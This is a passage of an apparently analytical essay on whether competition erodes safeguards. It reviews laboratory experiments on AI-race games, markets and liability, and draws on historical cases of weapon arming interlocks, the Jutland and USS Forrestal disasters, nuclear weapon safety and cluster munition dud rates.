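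Participants chose Unsafe 56% of the time under both caps. Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered this comparison, committing to it before they collected the data. They had also predicted that people's attitudes to risk, measured in a separate gambling task, would influence how often they chose Unsafe, but the data didn't support that either.

### What the null result can show

The result suggests that people under competition respond less to private risk than they do in the models, at least when the risk is already high. But the comparison included only 241 people, so the margin of error is, by a rough calculation, about six percentage points either way. The higher cap could have reduced Unsafe choices by five points without the experiment detecting it.

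Private risk may also matter more at lower levels. Under the 10% cap, participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time, about eight points more than under the 60% and 90% caps. (One caption in the paper has this difference backwards.) But the researchers added the 10% group after seeing the first results and ran it in later months. South Africans made up 69% of it, compared with 23% of the 60% group and 43% of the 90% group. In regressions that controlled for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

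The result can't show whether people protect themselves more than they protect others, because nobody in the race could hurt a bystander. It also provides little evidence about how people act when they risk ruin. A setback cost a player a few pounds at most, and the player still kept a £2 fee for taking part. Low stakes reduce the prize as well as the loss, so they don't obviously favour either choice, but no prize in the game could be worth as much as staying alive. Someone who accepts a 50% chance of losing £2 might refuse the same chance of losing a company or a life.

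Some participants may not have worked out the odds. Fernández Domingos and Han's model of the game, in which players copy strategies that earn more, fitted the data best when the copying was very noisy. With that much noise, a player who compares two strategies switches to one that earns 50 points more only 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A company can hire people to calculate such risks, and its lenders and insurers may calculate them too, so it might respond to risk to itself more than these players did.

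### How players responded to each other

After the preregistered tests showed no effect, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. These exploratory findings are weaker evidence, because some patterns can appear by chance when researchers check many.

The best predictor of an Unsafe choice was the rival's previous move. In the main regressions, its coefficient was about 0.6, enough to raise a player's chance of choosing Unsafe from 50% to about 65%. Some of this may come from players who are determined to take risks. Such a player may provoke a rival into choosing Unsafe and then choose Unsafe again, so the rival's move would predict the player's next one even if the player ignored it. In the preregistered regression, which gave each pair its own baseline, the coefficient fell to 0.28, enough to raise a 50% chance to only 57%, and narrowly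 missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057).

The evidence that falling behind made players reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. These figures, calculated from the paper's fullest regression, show that the effect of a lead depended on what both players had just done.

| Choices in the previous round | Change in the odds of choosing Unsafe for each step ahead |
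|---|---|
| Both Safe | −26% |
| Player Safe, rival Unsafe | −8% |
| Player Unsafe, rival Safe | +19% |
| Both Unsafe | +23% |

Players who were behind were significantly more likely to choose Unsafe only when both players had chosen Safe in the previous round. That effect was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the regression left out players' first-round choices (p = 0.11). After a player had chosen Unsafe, being ahead was associated with slightly more risk-taking. When the researchers estimated a single effect for all four situations, players who were behind were not more likely to choose Unsafe.

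The rules also gave players who were behind a reason to choose Unsafe that real companies lack. Only a winner could suffer a setback, so a player who expected to lose earned more from Unsafe in every round at no risk. A trailing AI lab can still be robbed, sued or damaged by its own system. The laggard's gamble in the model by Stafford and colleagues requires a real danger to the laggard, which was absent for much of this game.

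### When the harm falls on outsiders

In *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?*, Bartling, Weber and Yao (2015) studied the opposite case, a laboratory market in which the cheaper product harmed a third party but not the buyer or seller. Each market had six firms, five consumers and five bystanders, who all started each round with 100 points. A firm could make a harmful product at no cost or spend 10 points to make a harmless one. Both were worth 50 points to a consumer, but each sale of the harmful product took 60 points from a bystander. The groups played 24 rounds, and firms couldn't build a reputation between rounds. Bartling and Weber (2013) described the Swiss part of the experiment in an earlier paper with the same title.

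The harmless product made up about 45% of sales, though it would have disappeared if everyone had been selfish. Consumers paid more for it, but not the full 10 points extra, so firms gave up some profit too. A safeguard that protected only strangers therefore survived in almost half of the trades without a law requiring it. In the other trades, buyers and sellers saved 10 points by making a bystander lose 60.

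Bartling and Weber then increased competition by adding more firms. Prices fell, but the share of harmless products rose slightly. They suggest that consumers who saved money on the product may have been more willing to spend some of the savings on protecting a stranger. When other participants faced the same choices outside a market, they chose the harmless product only slightly more often.

These results depend on buyers who know about the harm and can pay to avoid it. When consumers had to look up which products were harmful, the harmless ones lost only a little market share, even if looking cost a small amount. But finding out how well an AI company filters requests about pathogens takes far more effort, and most of its customers have no reason to try.

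FORRT's *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, reports that a team again including Bartling successfully repeated the experiment in 2019. In that experiment, people's willingness to protect others changed only slightly when the harm was spread over many victims instead of concentrated on a few. Bengio and colleagues expect diffuse harms to weaken companies' incentives for safety. If they are right, this may be because scattered victims find it hard to sue or complain, not because decision-makers care less about them.

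Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023) showed in *Competition and moral behavior* that a single experiment on competition can be misleading. They invited research teams to design online experiments on whether competition affects moral behaviour, then randomly assigned 18,123 people to 45 of the designs. In one design, participants solved puzzles and reported their own scores, earning 10p per correct answer. In the competitive version, they also got a 70p bonus if they reported a higher score than another participant. In another design, groups of 25 people competed for £10 and afterwards decided how much of 50p to give to charity.

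On average, competition made behaviour slightly worse, by 0.086 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.027 to 0.144). A randomly chosen person from the competitive groups would have behaved worse than a randomly chosen person from the other groups about 52% of the time. The half of the designs that the teams rated highest showed no clear effect.

The results varied much more between designs than chance would explain. If the true effects follow a bell curve, competition would improve behaviour in about three out of ten designs. Huber and colleagues estimate that a single new experiment of this kind could plausibly produce any result from a harmful effect of 0.48 standard deviations to a beneficial one of 0.31. The same caution applies to the market experiment and the AI race, although the race measured risk-taking rather than morality.

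The puzzle design is closer than the charity design to the choice to drop a safeguard, because cheating helped a participant win. In 26 of the 45 designs, immoral behaviour could improve a participant's position. Huber and colleagues found no strong evidence that competition harmed moral behaviour more in those designs, but 45 designs are too few to rule out a moderate difference. Most of the designs measured cheating or generosity, and a person who lies about a puzzle score for 70p may still refuse to put a stranger in danger.

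Rewards for risk-taking had a stronger effect in *Risking Other People's Money* (Andersson, Holm and colleagues, 2013), an experiment in which a large random sample of people made decisions that exposed others to risk. Those who competed in a tournament that rewarded risk-taking, or had pay contracts with a similar incentive, exposed others to more risk than those who had neither, though altruistic people did so less. In the published version, Andersson and colleagues (2020) write that people responded "without much apparent concern for stakeholders". People with these pay contracts were in a similar position to a manager whose bonus depends on a launch and who loses little if the product harms someone.

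### Changing who pays within one experiment

The race and the market differ in too many ways to compare self-protection directly with protection of others. In *Relative Performance of Liability Rules*, Angelova, Armantier and colleagues (2013) changed who paid for an accident while keeping the accident and the precaution the same. They tested 180 students in Germany, in pairs made up of a decision-maker and a passive potential victim, with no rival.

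In each of five periods, there was a 5% chance of an accident that would take all of the victim's money. The decision-maker could reduce the chance to 1% by spending 1 point. Without liability, the decision-maker lost nothing in an accident, but under strict liability they had to compensate the victim as far as their own money allowed. The decision-maker started with 40 points, so liability raised their share of the loss from zero to 100% when the victim started with 30 points, and to at most 80% when the victim started with 50.

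A selfish person would buy the precaution whenever they were liable and never otherwise. When the victim had 30 points, the precaution cost 1 point and saved a liable decision-maker an expected 1.2. Decision-makers did buy more protection when they were liable, but the difference was smaller than predicted, and those who were not liable bought far more than predicted.

This is the most direct laboratory support for the idea that a larger own share helps preserve a safeguard. It also suggests that the difference between self-protecting and other-protecting safeguards is smaller than the idea implies, because some people pay to protect strangers and some don't protect themselves. The difference may have been small partly because little was at stake. In the 30-point case, a liable person gained an expected 0.2 points per period, about 3 euro cents, from buying the precaution.

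Liability may also affect behaviour by showing people what others expect of them. *Laws and Norms* reports an experiment in which people could benefit themselves by imposing losses on strangers. The experiment compared no law with two liability rules and included enforcement so weak that a selfish person would have ignored the rules. Liability strengthened pro-social behaviour, and strict liability seemed to have a stronger effect than a rule that charged people only when their action caused a net loss to society.

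How much a company saves by being careful can depend on how careful another company is. Garcia, Jacob and Lambert (2021), in *Efficiency of sharing liability rules*, studied pairs of firms that together caused environmental damage and could each invest in reducing it. The law then divided the cost of the damage between them. According to another version of the study, *Efficiency of Liability-Sharing Rules*, firms invested too little when they couldn't afford their share, and the better way of dividing the cost depended on the firms' relative solvency.

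In the experiment by Angelova and colleagues, by contrast, decision-makers who couldn't fully compensate the victim were just as careful as those who could. The two results are compatible because even those who couldn't pay in full had at least 35 points to lose, and the precaution was worth its cost to anyone liable for more than 25. Insolvency weakens a firm's reason to be careful only when the firm has too little left to lose to justify the cost of the precaution.

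In the AI race, a competitor's payoff depends even more on what its rivals do. A player who always plays Safe expects to earn 59 points against a Safe rival but only 5.4 against an Unsafe one. Similarly, the airlines in Kunreuther and Heal's example have less reason to screen luggage when their partners don't. If players in the race did respond to their rivals' moves, as the exploratory results suggest, one careless competitor could make the others less careful, even though each bears the whole risk of its own setback.

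No published experiment appears to vary who bears the loss while people are competing. Researchers could test this in the AI race game by making the setback fall on the winner in some games and on a passive third person in others. They would also need versions without a rival, to check whether competition reduces one kind of protection more than the other. Detecting a small difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two versions would take roughly 400 people in each, and the results of Huber and colleagues suggest repeating the test with several designs. The players would still be individuals risking a few pounds each. In a company, the people who decide whether to keep a safeguard may not be the ones who lose money when it fails, so the experiment would also need teams in which one person makes the choice and another loses the money.

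## Weapon arming interlocks and other devices that protect the side carrying the weapon

The players in these experiments risked a few pounds, while sailors who sleep one deck below loaded bombs risk their lives. If bearing a large share of the loss is enough to make people keep a safeguard, we would expect warship crews to keep theirs. Navies have kept some of these safeguards for decades, but crews have bypassed others to fire or launch faster, and many sailors have died as a result.

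### How an arming interlock works

An arming interlock keeps a weapon from being able to explode until it detects conditions such as launch and a safe distance from the crew. It is part of the fuze, the device that sets off the main explosive. *Safety and Arming Device Design Principles* (Fowler, 1999), a guide for US Navy engineers, describes a basic design in which a barrier separates a small, sensitive detonator from the main charge. If heat or a knock sets off the detonator in storage, the barrier blocks the shock. Arming the weapon moves the barrier out of the way. Fowler counts any unintended arming as a safety failure, even if nothing explodes.

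US fuzes must meet the military standard MIL-STD-1316. The text reposted by Integrated Publishing requires at least two independent safety features, each able to prevent arming on its own. They must respond to different physical conditions, and at least one must normally sense something that happens only after the weapon has started to move or has left its launcher. For example, a bomb that falls off a trolley gets a jolt, but not the long rush of air that follows a drop from an aircraft. The fuze must also delay arming until the weapon is a safe distance away, and it must be impossible to arm an assembled fuze by hand.

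Requiring several features makes an accident much less likely because their failure probabilities multiply. Kunstmann, in *Shipboard Submunition Fuze Safety and Reliability Improvement*, gives the example of three features that each fail one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all three fail together only one time in a thousand:

1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10 = 1/1,000

The standard allows at most one failure in a million before the arming sequence starts. Two equally reliable features can meet this limit if each fails at most once in 1,000 times. With three, each can fail once in 100 times, so a designer can add another ordinary feature instead of using two exceptionally reliable ones.

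This works only if the features don't share a weakness. Suppose one fault, such as a power surge, releases all three features in Kunstmann's example one time in a hundred. The chance of failure is then about 1.1%, 11 times the result of the multiplication. Sauerlaender (2001), in *Design Methodology for Safe and Arm Devices*, reports that fuze engineers think the choice of arming conditions contributes most to safety.

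Each added safety feature also makes the weapon less reliable, because every feature must release correctly for the weapon to work. If three features each do so 99% of the time, about 3% of weapons never arm. The arming delay can also cause failures, because a weapon may hit its target before it arms. During the Falklands War in 1982, Argentine pilots flew so low to avoid British defences that many of their bombs hit ships before the fuzes had armed. Argentina responded by fitting devices that slowed the bombs' fall, which gave the fuzes more time to arm.

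For a ship's crew, the protection is usually worth far more than this. Suppose, with invented figures, that a carrier takes 1,000 bombs on a deployment and that each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of going off by accident without an interlock. The crew would face roughly a 10% chance of at least one explosion. An interlock that cut the chance per bomb to 1 in a million would lower the crew's risk to 0.1%. An explosion on board can set off other weapons and the ship's fuel. *Weapons Systems and Explosives Safety in a Joint Warfighting Environment* (2005), from the Navy's Ordnance Safety & Security Activity, points out that the crew has nowhere to escape.

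### Magazine precautions at Jutland

In the First World War, British battlecruisers, fast warships with heavy guns and relatively thin armour, had simpler protection against their own explosives. They stored cordite, the propellant for their shells, in magazines deep inside the ship. According to the blog Naval Gazing (2018), metal containers and flashproof doors were supposed to keep fire from reaching the magazines, but the British had systematically undermined these precautions to fire faster and carry more ammunition.

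After the Battle of Dogger Bank in 1915, Vice-Admiral David Beatty, who commanded the battlecruisers, decided that his ships had failed to destroy their German opponents because they fired too slowly, so he encouraged faster firing. According to Naval Gazing, firing early and quickly was also supposed to distract the German gunners. A British gunner could therefore believe that bypassing the precautions made him safer, because the enemy might sink his ship before a fire did.

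At the Battle of Jutland on 31 May 1916, the battlecruisers Indefatigable, Queen Mary and Invincible each took only a few hits before an internal explosion destroyed the ship within seconds, as Lambert (1998) describes in *"Our Bloody Ships" or "Our Bloody System"?*. About 3,300 men died on the three ships, and only about 30 survived. These ships account for almost half of the British fleet's 6,768 killed and wounded, a total given by Cambridge Blog.

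The emphasis on fast firing gained the British little. In the first phase of the battle, their ships scored only six hits while the Germans scored at least 22, according to Defence-in-Depth's *The Battle of Jutland* (2016). The British had inaccurate ranges, smoke obscured their view, and some of their turrets couldn't yet point at the enemy, all problems that faster loading would not have solved.

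Historians still disagree about why the ships exploded. Lambert blames the practice of stacking bags of cordite in the turrets to increase the rate of fire, according to *Eugene Rasor's Bibliography*, which adds that an investigation after the battle reached no agreement. Nearly all authorities agree that the ships had too little armour. Cambridge Blog points to the cordite itself, because fires in British propellant were more likely to become magazine explosions. Vice-Admiral B. M. Chambers later blamed the ships' design, writing that they lacked a device to isolate the magazines from a fire around the guns, according to the Press Association's *The Battle of Jutland*. If he was right, the crews had less protection to give up than Lambert's explanation suggests.

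Beatty's flagship, Lion, provides some evidence that the crews' practices mattered. Its chief gunner, Alexander Grant, recalled in his memoirs that he had restored the magazine rules before the battle. A German shell burned out one of Lion's turrets, but the ship survived. One example isn't enough to settle the question, particularly as the crew also flooded the magazine in time.

### Skipped rocket precautions on USS Forrestal

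The records are much better for USS Forrestal, an American aircraft carrier that was bombing North Vietnam in July 1967. On 29 July, a Zuni rocket fired by itself from a parked F-4 fighter and tore open the fuel tank of an aircraft across the deck. The burning fuel surrounded old bombs, which began to explode. The fire killed 134 people and injured 161, according to *H-008-6* (Cox, 2017), a history by the director of the Navy's history office.

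Six interlocks were supposed to make such an accident impossible, as In Compliance Magazine's *Was it the Radar?* explains. Three were in the cockpit, where the pilot had to select the rockets, turn on a master switch and press the trigger. A fourth blocked firing while the landing gear doors were open. The other two, on the rocket launcher, were a removable pin that interrupted the circuit and a plug that connected the launcher to the aircraft. Weapons crews were supposed to insert the plug and pull the pin at the catapult, just before take-off. But pilots and squadron commanders complained that connecting the plugs there could add minutes to a launch, so crews began doing both earlier.

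The F-4's pilot caused an electrical surge by switching from an external power cart to the aircraft's own generators. The surge could jump directly from the launcher's power line to its firing line, so the switches in the aircraft provided no protection. This single surge bypassed four of the six interlocks, and the crew had already removed the other two. If each interlock had failed one time in ten, independently of the others, all six would have failed together one time in a million.

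Having several safeguards may have made it easier to skip one. The pilot, James Bangert, was his squadron's weapons safety officer and disliked the early connection, but thought the pin was still in place. The National Interest's *How a Tragic Fire Nearly Destroyed a U.S. Navy Aircraft Carrier* (2019), which draws on a book by Peter Davies, reports that different personnel supervised the pin and the plug and apparently did not realise that crews were skipping both precautions. In Compliance Magazine instead reports that the same petty officer connected the plug and removed the pin on Bangert's aircraft.

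It is also unclear who approved the shortcut. Crews from other carriers had described it to Forrestal's crew, whose supervisors believed earlier captains had signed a waiver. Forrestal's captain, John Beling, testified that nobody had told him about it and that he would have refused. Naval Safety Command's *USS Forrestal (CVA 59) Fire* lists waivers and improvised procedures under combat time pressure among the underlying causes, along with flaws in the launcher's design.

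Those flaws make it harder to blame the crew. James Russell, a retired admiral who led a second inquiry, found that the switch beneath the pin often short-circuited even with the pin in place. Leaving the pin in might therefore not have prevented the accident. Waiting to connect the plug until the aircraft reached the catapult probably would have, because the surge would have passed by then. *Fire Aboard Ship* (Collins, 2017), a Navy account, also attributes the launch to a plug inserted too early. Some later engineering books blamed the ship's radar instead, but In Compliance Magazine rejects this because the rocket fired at the moment Bangert switched power.

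Beling did knowingly accept a different danger. The Navy was dropping modern 1,000-pound bombs faster than factories could replace them, so a supply ship had delivered bombs that were more than a decade old and in very poor condition. Cox writes that Forrestal's ordnance officer wanted to throw them overboard and that Beling considered them an extreme hazard. Beling kept them because getting rid of them would have meant cancelling the day's mission. Firefighters trained on modern bombs expected about ten minutes before one exploded in a fire. The first old bomb exploded after 94 seconds and killed most of the specialised firefighting team.

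Beling was on board and understood much of the danger, so he didn't make this decision because he had little at stake personally. Others on the ship had as much to lose but no say. Stewart (2004) reports in *The Impact of the USS Forrestal's 1967 Fire* that 50 members of the night crew died in their sleeping quarters. The side carrying the weapons bore almost the whole loss, but those who died were not always the people who had wanted faster launches.

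Officials also disagreed about who was to blame. The official investigation found errors in the rocket safety checks but held nobody on board directly responsible, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *USS Forrestal (CVA-59)*. The commander of the Atlantic Fleet disagreed and reprimanded Beling. The head of the Navy removed the reprimand, but his successor cancelled Beling's orders to command a carrier group.

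### Boards that stand outside the crew

In 1968, after the Forrestal fire and other carrier accidents, the Navy established the Weapon System Explosives Safety Review Board to oversee weapon programmes independently. *Department of Defense Explosives Safety Board* describes a similar board that Congress had created for the armed forces in 1928, two years after an explosion at a Navy ammunition depot in New Jersey killed 21 people and damaged nearby communities.

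The Navy's board examines each fuze design and must approve it before operational tests and again before service. Sauerlaender warns engineers that a customer's wishes may contradict the safety rules. If they agree to drop a requirement, they must record the reasons for the board. Accepting a more dangerous remaining risk requires a more senior official. According to Ordnance Safety & Security Activity, an assistant secretary of the Navy must accept a high risk, while a programme manager can accept a moderate or low one. The Army and the Air Force have their own boards.

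These rules make it harder for a few people under pressure to weaken a weapon's design, but they still allow exceptions. In 1994, when Army helicopters operated from the carrier USS Eisenhower, the Navy refused to allow "hot tube loading", a risky way of loading their rockets. In late 2001, during the war in Afghanistan, special forces on USS Kitty Hawk received a waiver for the same practice, and another to bring aboard weapons that lacked protection against heat. Wartime needs could still override the usual precautions, although this time through a formal decision.

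Formal review also can't ensure that sailors follow procedures on deck. Naval Safety Command draws this lesson from Forrestal, where it believes individuals defeated a robust system of controls by not complying with it. A fuze that nobody can arm by hand is harder to defeat this way than a pin that a sailor can pull out.

### Nuclear weapons and the cost of "never"

The conflict between safety and reliability is sharper for nuclear weapons, which must always work when the president orders their use and never explode otherwise. Weapon designers call this the "always/never" requirement. A safeguard that makes accidents less likely can also make a weapon less likely to work in a war.

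In January 1961, a B-52 bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. Parker Jones, a safety engineer at Sandia National Laboratories, concluded in 1969 that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a nuclear explosion. Three of the eight crew died in the crash. A nuclear explosion would have killed far more people on the ground, so a safeguard on such a bomb protects the country that owns it much more than the crew carrying it.

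In 1968, the US government limited the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion to one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and one in a million in an accident. To meet these limits, Sandia developed Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety. It isolates the electrical parts that can set off the weapon and lets power through only after a distinctive signal that an accident is very unlikely to imitate. Other parts are designed to fail early in a fire, so that the weapon becomes inoperable before its protection fails.

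New weapons received the system from 1977, but many older ones stayed in service without it. Eric Schlosser's history of American nuclear accidents describes how Bob Peurifoy, a Sandia engineer, spent years urging officials to modify or retire them. Air Force and Pentagon officials often preferred to spend the money on new weapons, and they could point to decades without an accidental nuclear explosion. In *Assessment of the Safety of US Nuclear Weapons*, Kidder also called the nuclear safety record perfect after 45 years. But that record depended on one switch in North Carolina, so it is weak evidence of whether the risk was one in a million.

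A panel led by the physicist Sidney Drell reviewed the arsenal for Congress in December 1990, 22 years after the government had set its limits. According to *Nuclear weapon safety*, the government still had to modify or retire most of the weapons to meet modern safety criteria. The panel recommended electrical safety systems for every weapon, and explosives that resist accidental detonation for all bombs and cruise missiles carried by aircraft. Drell, Foster and Townes (1990) noted in *Nuclear Warhead Safety* that the government had already taken one type of short-range missile off bombers on alert because of safety concerns. Because of budget limits and technical and operational problems, the Air Force did not plan to replace all of these missiles before 1998.

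Performance was another reason to accept less safety. The Navy chose a more sensitive explosive for the warheads on its Trident II submarine missiles because the safer kind was heavier and would have reduced the missiles' range or the number of warheads they could carry. An accident while loading a missile could have scattered plutonium over the Navy's own base and the towns around it.

The panel also wanted more independent oversight. Hansard's *Nuclear weapon safety* records a British defence minister telling parliament that Drell had recommended a committee similar to Britain's own nuclear weapons safety committee. According to the Los Alamos Study Group's *Nuclear Weapons Safety*, the United States had mostly resolved the panel's concerns by the mid-1990s, partly by retiring older weapons. The end of the Cold War had made retirement much easier, so this doesn't show that, under the earlier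 pressure, the services would have given up everything that safety required.

Permissive action links are coded locks that keep a nuclear weapon from arming until someone enters a code from a higher authority. In 1962, President Kennedy ordered them for American nuclear weapons in Europe, partly because allied forces held some of those weapons. The locks protect an adversary from an attack that no government ordered. They also protect the United States and its allies from the retaliation that would follow, and from thieves who might use a stolen weapon against them.

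Many commanders resisted the locks because a missing code or a broken communication link could leave them unable to fire in a war. The Navy didn't put comparable locks on its submarine missiles until the 1990s. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said the Air Force kept the codes on Minuteman missiles at eight zeros until 1977, which would have made the locks almost useless. The Air Force has denied this. If Blair was right, its officers satisfied a rule imposed from above while avoiding the delay it was meant to create.

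### Why some of these safeguards lasted

The threat to the crew's own lives only partly explains why fuze interlocks have lasted, since sailors on the Forrestal faced the same kind of threat and still skipped precautions. How much each precaution slows the crew better explains the difference. A fuze's safety features release automatically during launch, so they don't slow the crew down. The rocket plug took time before every flight, and careful handling of cordite slowed every gun. Among AI safeguards, permission prompts resemble the plug because they interrupt the agent's work each time.

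Interlocks are also harder to remove. Removing one from a fuze would require redesigning the fuze or working on a live explosive, whereas a sailor could remove the Forrestal's pin in seconds. The review board stops manufacturers from quietly dropping a safety feature to save money or make more weapons work. It also guards against safeguards that protect other people but endanger the ship. Self-destruct fuzes, for example, can make small bombs more likely to explode if they spill out on board.

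The boards were created partly for self-protection. The Navy set up its own after losing sailors, aircraft and the use of a major ship. Repairs and losses on Forrestal alone cost more than $130 million. Stricter rules therefore benefited the Navy as a whole, even when they inconvenienced a particular crew. The long delay with nuclear weapons suggests that people are less willing to guard against a possible loss when it has never happened and when prevention competes with new weapons for money.

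This history includes no clean comparison of the same crews using similar weapons with and without a board. Famous disasters are also a misleading guide to how often crews break rules, because few people write about launches where everyone waited to connect the plug. The war in Ukraine may eventually provide better evidence. Small workshops and military units there have built attack drones outside the usual peacetime review, and some have added improvised arming switches to protect the people who handle them. This suggests that crews will adopt a cheap safeguard for themselves without a board forcing them to, but anecdotes can't show how many drones have such switches or how often crews bypass them when in a hurry.

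## Weapon features that protect civilians

A weapon's arming interlock protects the sailors who live beside it, and other parts of the weapon can protect civilians where it lands. Cluster munitions allow an unusually close comparison of these two kinds of protection, because American engineers have had to make a single fuze meet one limit on the danger to the weapon's handlers and another on the danger to civilians.

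A cluster munition is a shell, rocket or bomb that opens in the air and scatters smaller explosives, called submunitions, over a wide area. A submunition that fails to explode when it lands, called a dud, may explode years later when a child picks it up or a farmer disturbs it. One salvo of 12 rockets can scatter 7,728 submunitions, according to *A Guide to Cluster Munitions* (2009), a handbook from GICHD, a demining centre in Geneva. Even if only 1% failed, about 77 duds would remain. The clearance programme in Laos assumes that 30% of the American submunitions dropped there failed, which would have left 78 million duds.

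Cluster munitions killed or injured at least 1,063 people in 2025, 87% of them civilians, according to Mines Action Canada (2026). Attacks caused 946 of these casualties, and submunitions left unexploded after earlier attacks (duds) caused the other 117. Preventing duds would therefore not stop most of the harm in a year of heavy fighting, but duds are still killing people in Laos more than 50 years after the bombing stopped.

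### How duds happen and how fuzes can prevent them

A common type of artillery bomblet trails a fabric ribbon as it falls. The ribbon's drag turns the bomblet nose down and unscrews the arming mechanism. The impact then drives a striker into a detonator. If the bomblet lands at a bad angle or too softly, the striker may not hit hard enough to set off the detonator. In southern Lebanon in 2006, orchards and bushes slowed many bomblets. Some came to rest with the striker touching the detonator, so a slight movement could set them off.

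A back-up fuze gives a bomblet a second way to explode. Some back-up fuzes contain a loose ball bearing that pushes a firing pin whichever way the bomblet lands. If the back-up fuze also fails on impact, a later knock can still move the ball, which makes the remaining duds more dangerous. An expert cited by GICHD thinks this is largely why one type of American bomblet killed more people in Kosovo than all the landmines there.

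A self-destruct device explodes the bomblet after a set time if the main fuze has failed. Self-neutralisation, or self-deactivation, leaves the explosive intact but disables something the fuze needs, for example by letting a battery run down. A child who picks up the bomblet is then much less likely to set it off, though it still isn't safe.

Self-destruct devices have reduced duds by less than their makers promised. American tests of artillery and rocket bomblets without these devices found dud rates of 3 to 23%, according to Human Rights Watch's *Survey of Cluster Munitions Produced and Stockpiled* (2007). The Israeli manufacturer of the M85, a bomblet with such a device, claimed a rate of 0.06%, counting only hazardous duds. Norwegian and British tests of more than 20,000 M85s found rates of 1.3 to 2.3%. The M85s that Israel used in Lebanon still appeared to leave far fewer duds than older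 types.

### Two requirements for one fuze

In a 2006 US Navy briefing, Kunstmann listed two requirements for submunitions carried on ships. The Navy's weapon safety board wanted the chance that a submunition would arm after accidentally spilling out of its container to be less than one in a million. The Secretary of Defense wanted no more than 1% of new submunitions to be duds, meaning that they failed to explode when soldiers used them.

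The Army was trying to reach 99% reliability by adding self-destruct devices to existing fuzes. Navy officials objected in a 2004 letter that such bomblets would "reliably function regardless of how they are expelled". If an accident breaks open a rocket on deck, the crew is safer if the spilled bomblets don't explode, but duds left on a battlefield endanger the people who later live there. A feature that helps bomblets explode in both situations protects those people but puts the crew at greater risk.

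Kunstmann's solution was to put two complete fuzes in each submunition, either of which could set it off. If each fuze works 90% of the time, both fail together only 1% of the time:

1 − (0.1 × 0.1) = 0.99

The second fuze also gives the submunition a second way to arm by accident, so each fuze must be twice as safe as a single one. Kunstmann calculated what this would require of each safety feature in a fuze with three, assuming the rest of the fuze works perfectly.

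| Requirement | One fuze | Two fuzes |
|---|---|---|
| Each fuze works when needed | 99% | 90% |
| Each fuze arms by accident | At most 1 in 1 million | At most 1 in 2 million |
| Each safety feature releases when needed | 99.7% | 96.5% |
| Each safety feature releases by accident | At most 1 in 100 | At most 1 in 126 |

With two fuzes, each safety feature can be allowed to fail to release about ten times as often, while the limit on accidental release becomes only slightly stricter. A second fuze can therefore protect both the ship and the civilians, if someone pays for it. Kunstmann hoped to make it cheaply from tiny mechanical parts manufactured like computer chips.

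As with safety features, the multiplication holds only if the two fuzes don't share a weakness, such as a ribbon that can tangle and disable both. Two Army engineers, Amabile and Hartranft, concluded in *High Reliability Fuzing Architecture for Cluster Munitions* (2010) that a reliable design needed independent ways of arming. They also warned that back-up parts might require extra safety features.

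One limit applies to a rare accident that could destroy a ship with thousands of people on board. The other applies to bomblets that soldiers fire on purpose, a few of which will certainly fail, though most duds never hurt anyone. Because these risks differ, the limits don't show that the Pentagon valued a sailor's life 10,000 times as highly as a civilian's. That comparison would require the expected deaths on each side, which the briefing doesn't give. According to the briefing, several widely used submunitions met neither requirement, so the military didn't always meet even the limit that protected its own crews.

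### American limits on duds

Defense Secretary William Cohen set the 99% requirement in a 2001 policy. It applied to submunitions produced from 2005 onwards, but not to the existing stock. In 2004 that stock contained about 728 million submunitions, according to Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *United States Cluster Munition Ban Policy*.

In 2008, Defense Secretary Robert Gates went much further and barred American forces from using any cluster munition that left more than 1% of its submunitions unexploded after 2018, with no waivers. Until then, a senior regional commander had to approve each use. The rule would have made the military give up more than 99.9% of its stock, because only one type met the standard.

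Engineers had ten years to find replacements. By 2010, Amabile and Hartranft reported that adding self-destruct fuzes to old bomblets had not brought duds below 1%. Self-neutralising fuzes couldn't satisfy the rule, which counted every unexploded bomblet, including disabled ones. The rule therefore removed the incentive to adopt a partial remedy that might have saved lives. The engineers also complained that soldiers had lost a useful weapon and were using less effective substitutes.

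Deputy Defense Secretary Patrick Shanahan cancelled the ban on 30 November 2017, thirteen months before it was due to start. "We must not lose our qualitative and quantitative competitive advantage," he wrote in a memo quoted by the Federation of American Scientists. A Pentagon spokesman said that removing the weapons would create "a critical capability gap" (Doubleday 2017, *DOD to retain stockpiles of 'relatively safe' cluster munitions*). Ryan Boone, an analyst quoted in CSBA's *Pentagon Eases Restrictions on Cluster Munitions*, defended the decision as a way to buy time while Russia and others fielded new weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cluster Munitions*, commanders could now approve the old munitions to meet urgent wartime needs, and the military had no deadline for replacing them.

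Shanahan kept restrictions on new purchases. A new cluster munition had to meet the 1% limit, comply with the international ban, or have electronic safeguards that included self-destruction and deactivation within 15 minutes. The military thus kept the part of the safeguard that burdened it little and dropped the part that would have taken weapons away. There appears to be no comparable public decision to relax the limit on accidental arming aboard ships, although a waiver for a particular weapon might never become public.

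Congress had separately restricted exports of cluster munitions with dud rates above 1%. In 2023 the Pentagon said the shells it was considering for Ukraine had dud rates below 2.35%, according to Defense Daily's *Cluster Munitions Under Consideration For Ukraine Have Dud Rate Below 2.35%*. Human Rights Watch (2025) counted at least seven transfers announced by the United States between July 2023 and October 2024. In August 2026, the State Department notified Congress of a planned transfer of nearly 50,000 more American-made cluster munitions, according to Handicap International (2026).

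The United States is also buying new cluster munitions. In September 2025, the Pentagon signed a contract worth up to $829 million with Tomer, an Israeli state-owned company, for an artillery shell that scatters nine bomblets. Contractors say its dud rate is below 1% in tests, but an analyst quoted in Responsible Statecraft's *New US cluster bombs pose 'severe, foreseeable dangers'* doubts that tests predict performance in the field. In March 2026, five members of Congress asked the Pentagon for the shell's dud rate and the current status of US policy. They pointed out that duds also endanger the American specialists who clear them (Jacobs and Houlahan, 2026).

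### Danger to the army that fired them

Besides those specialists, the user's own soldiers are at risk, because they may have to advance through an area that their artillery has just hit. An expert cited by GICHD gives two reasons for self-destruct devices: protecting friendly troops and protecting civilians. When Gates announced his rule in 2008, the trade journalist Malenic also described it as benefiting both groups.

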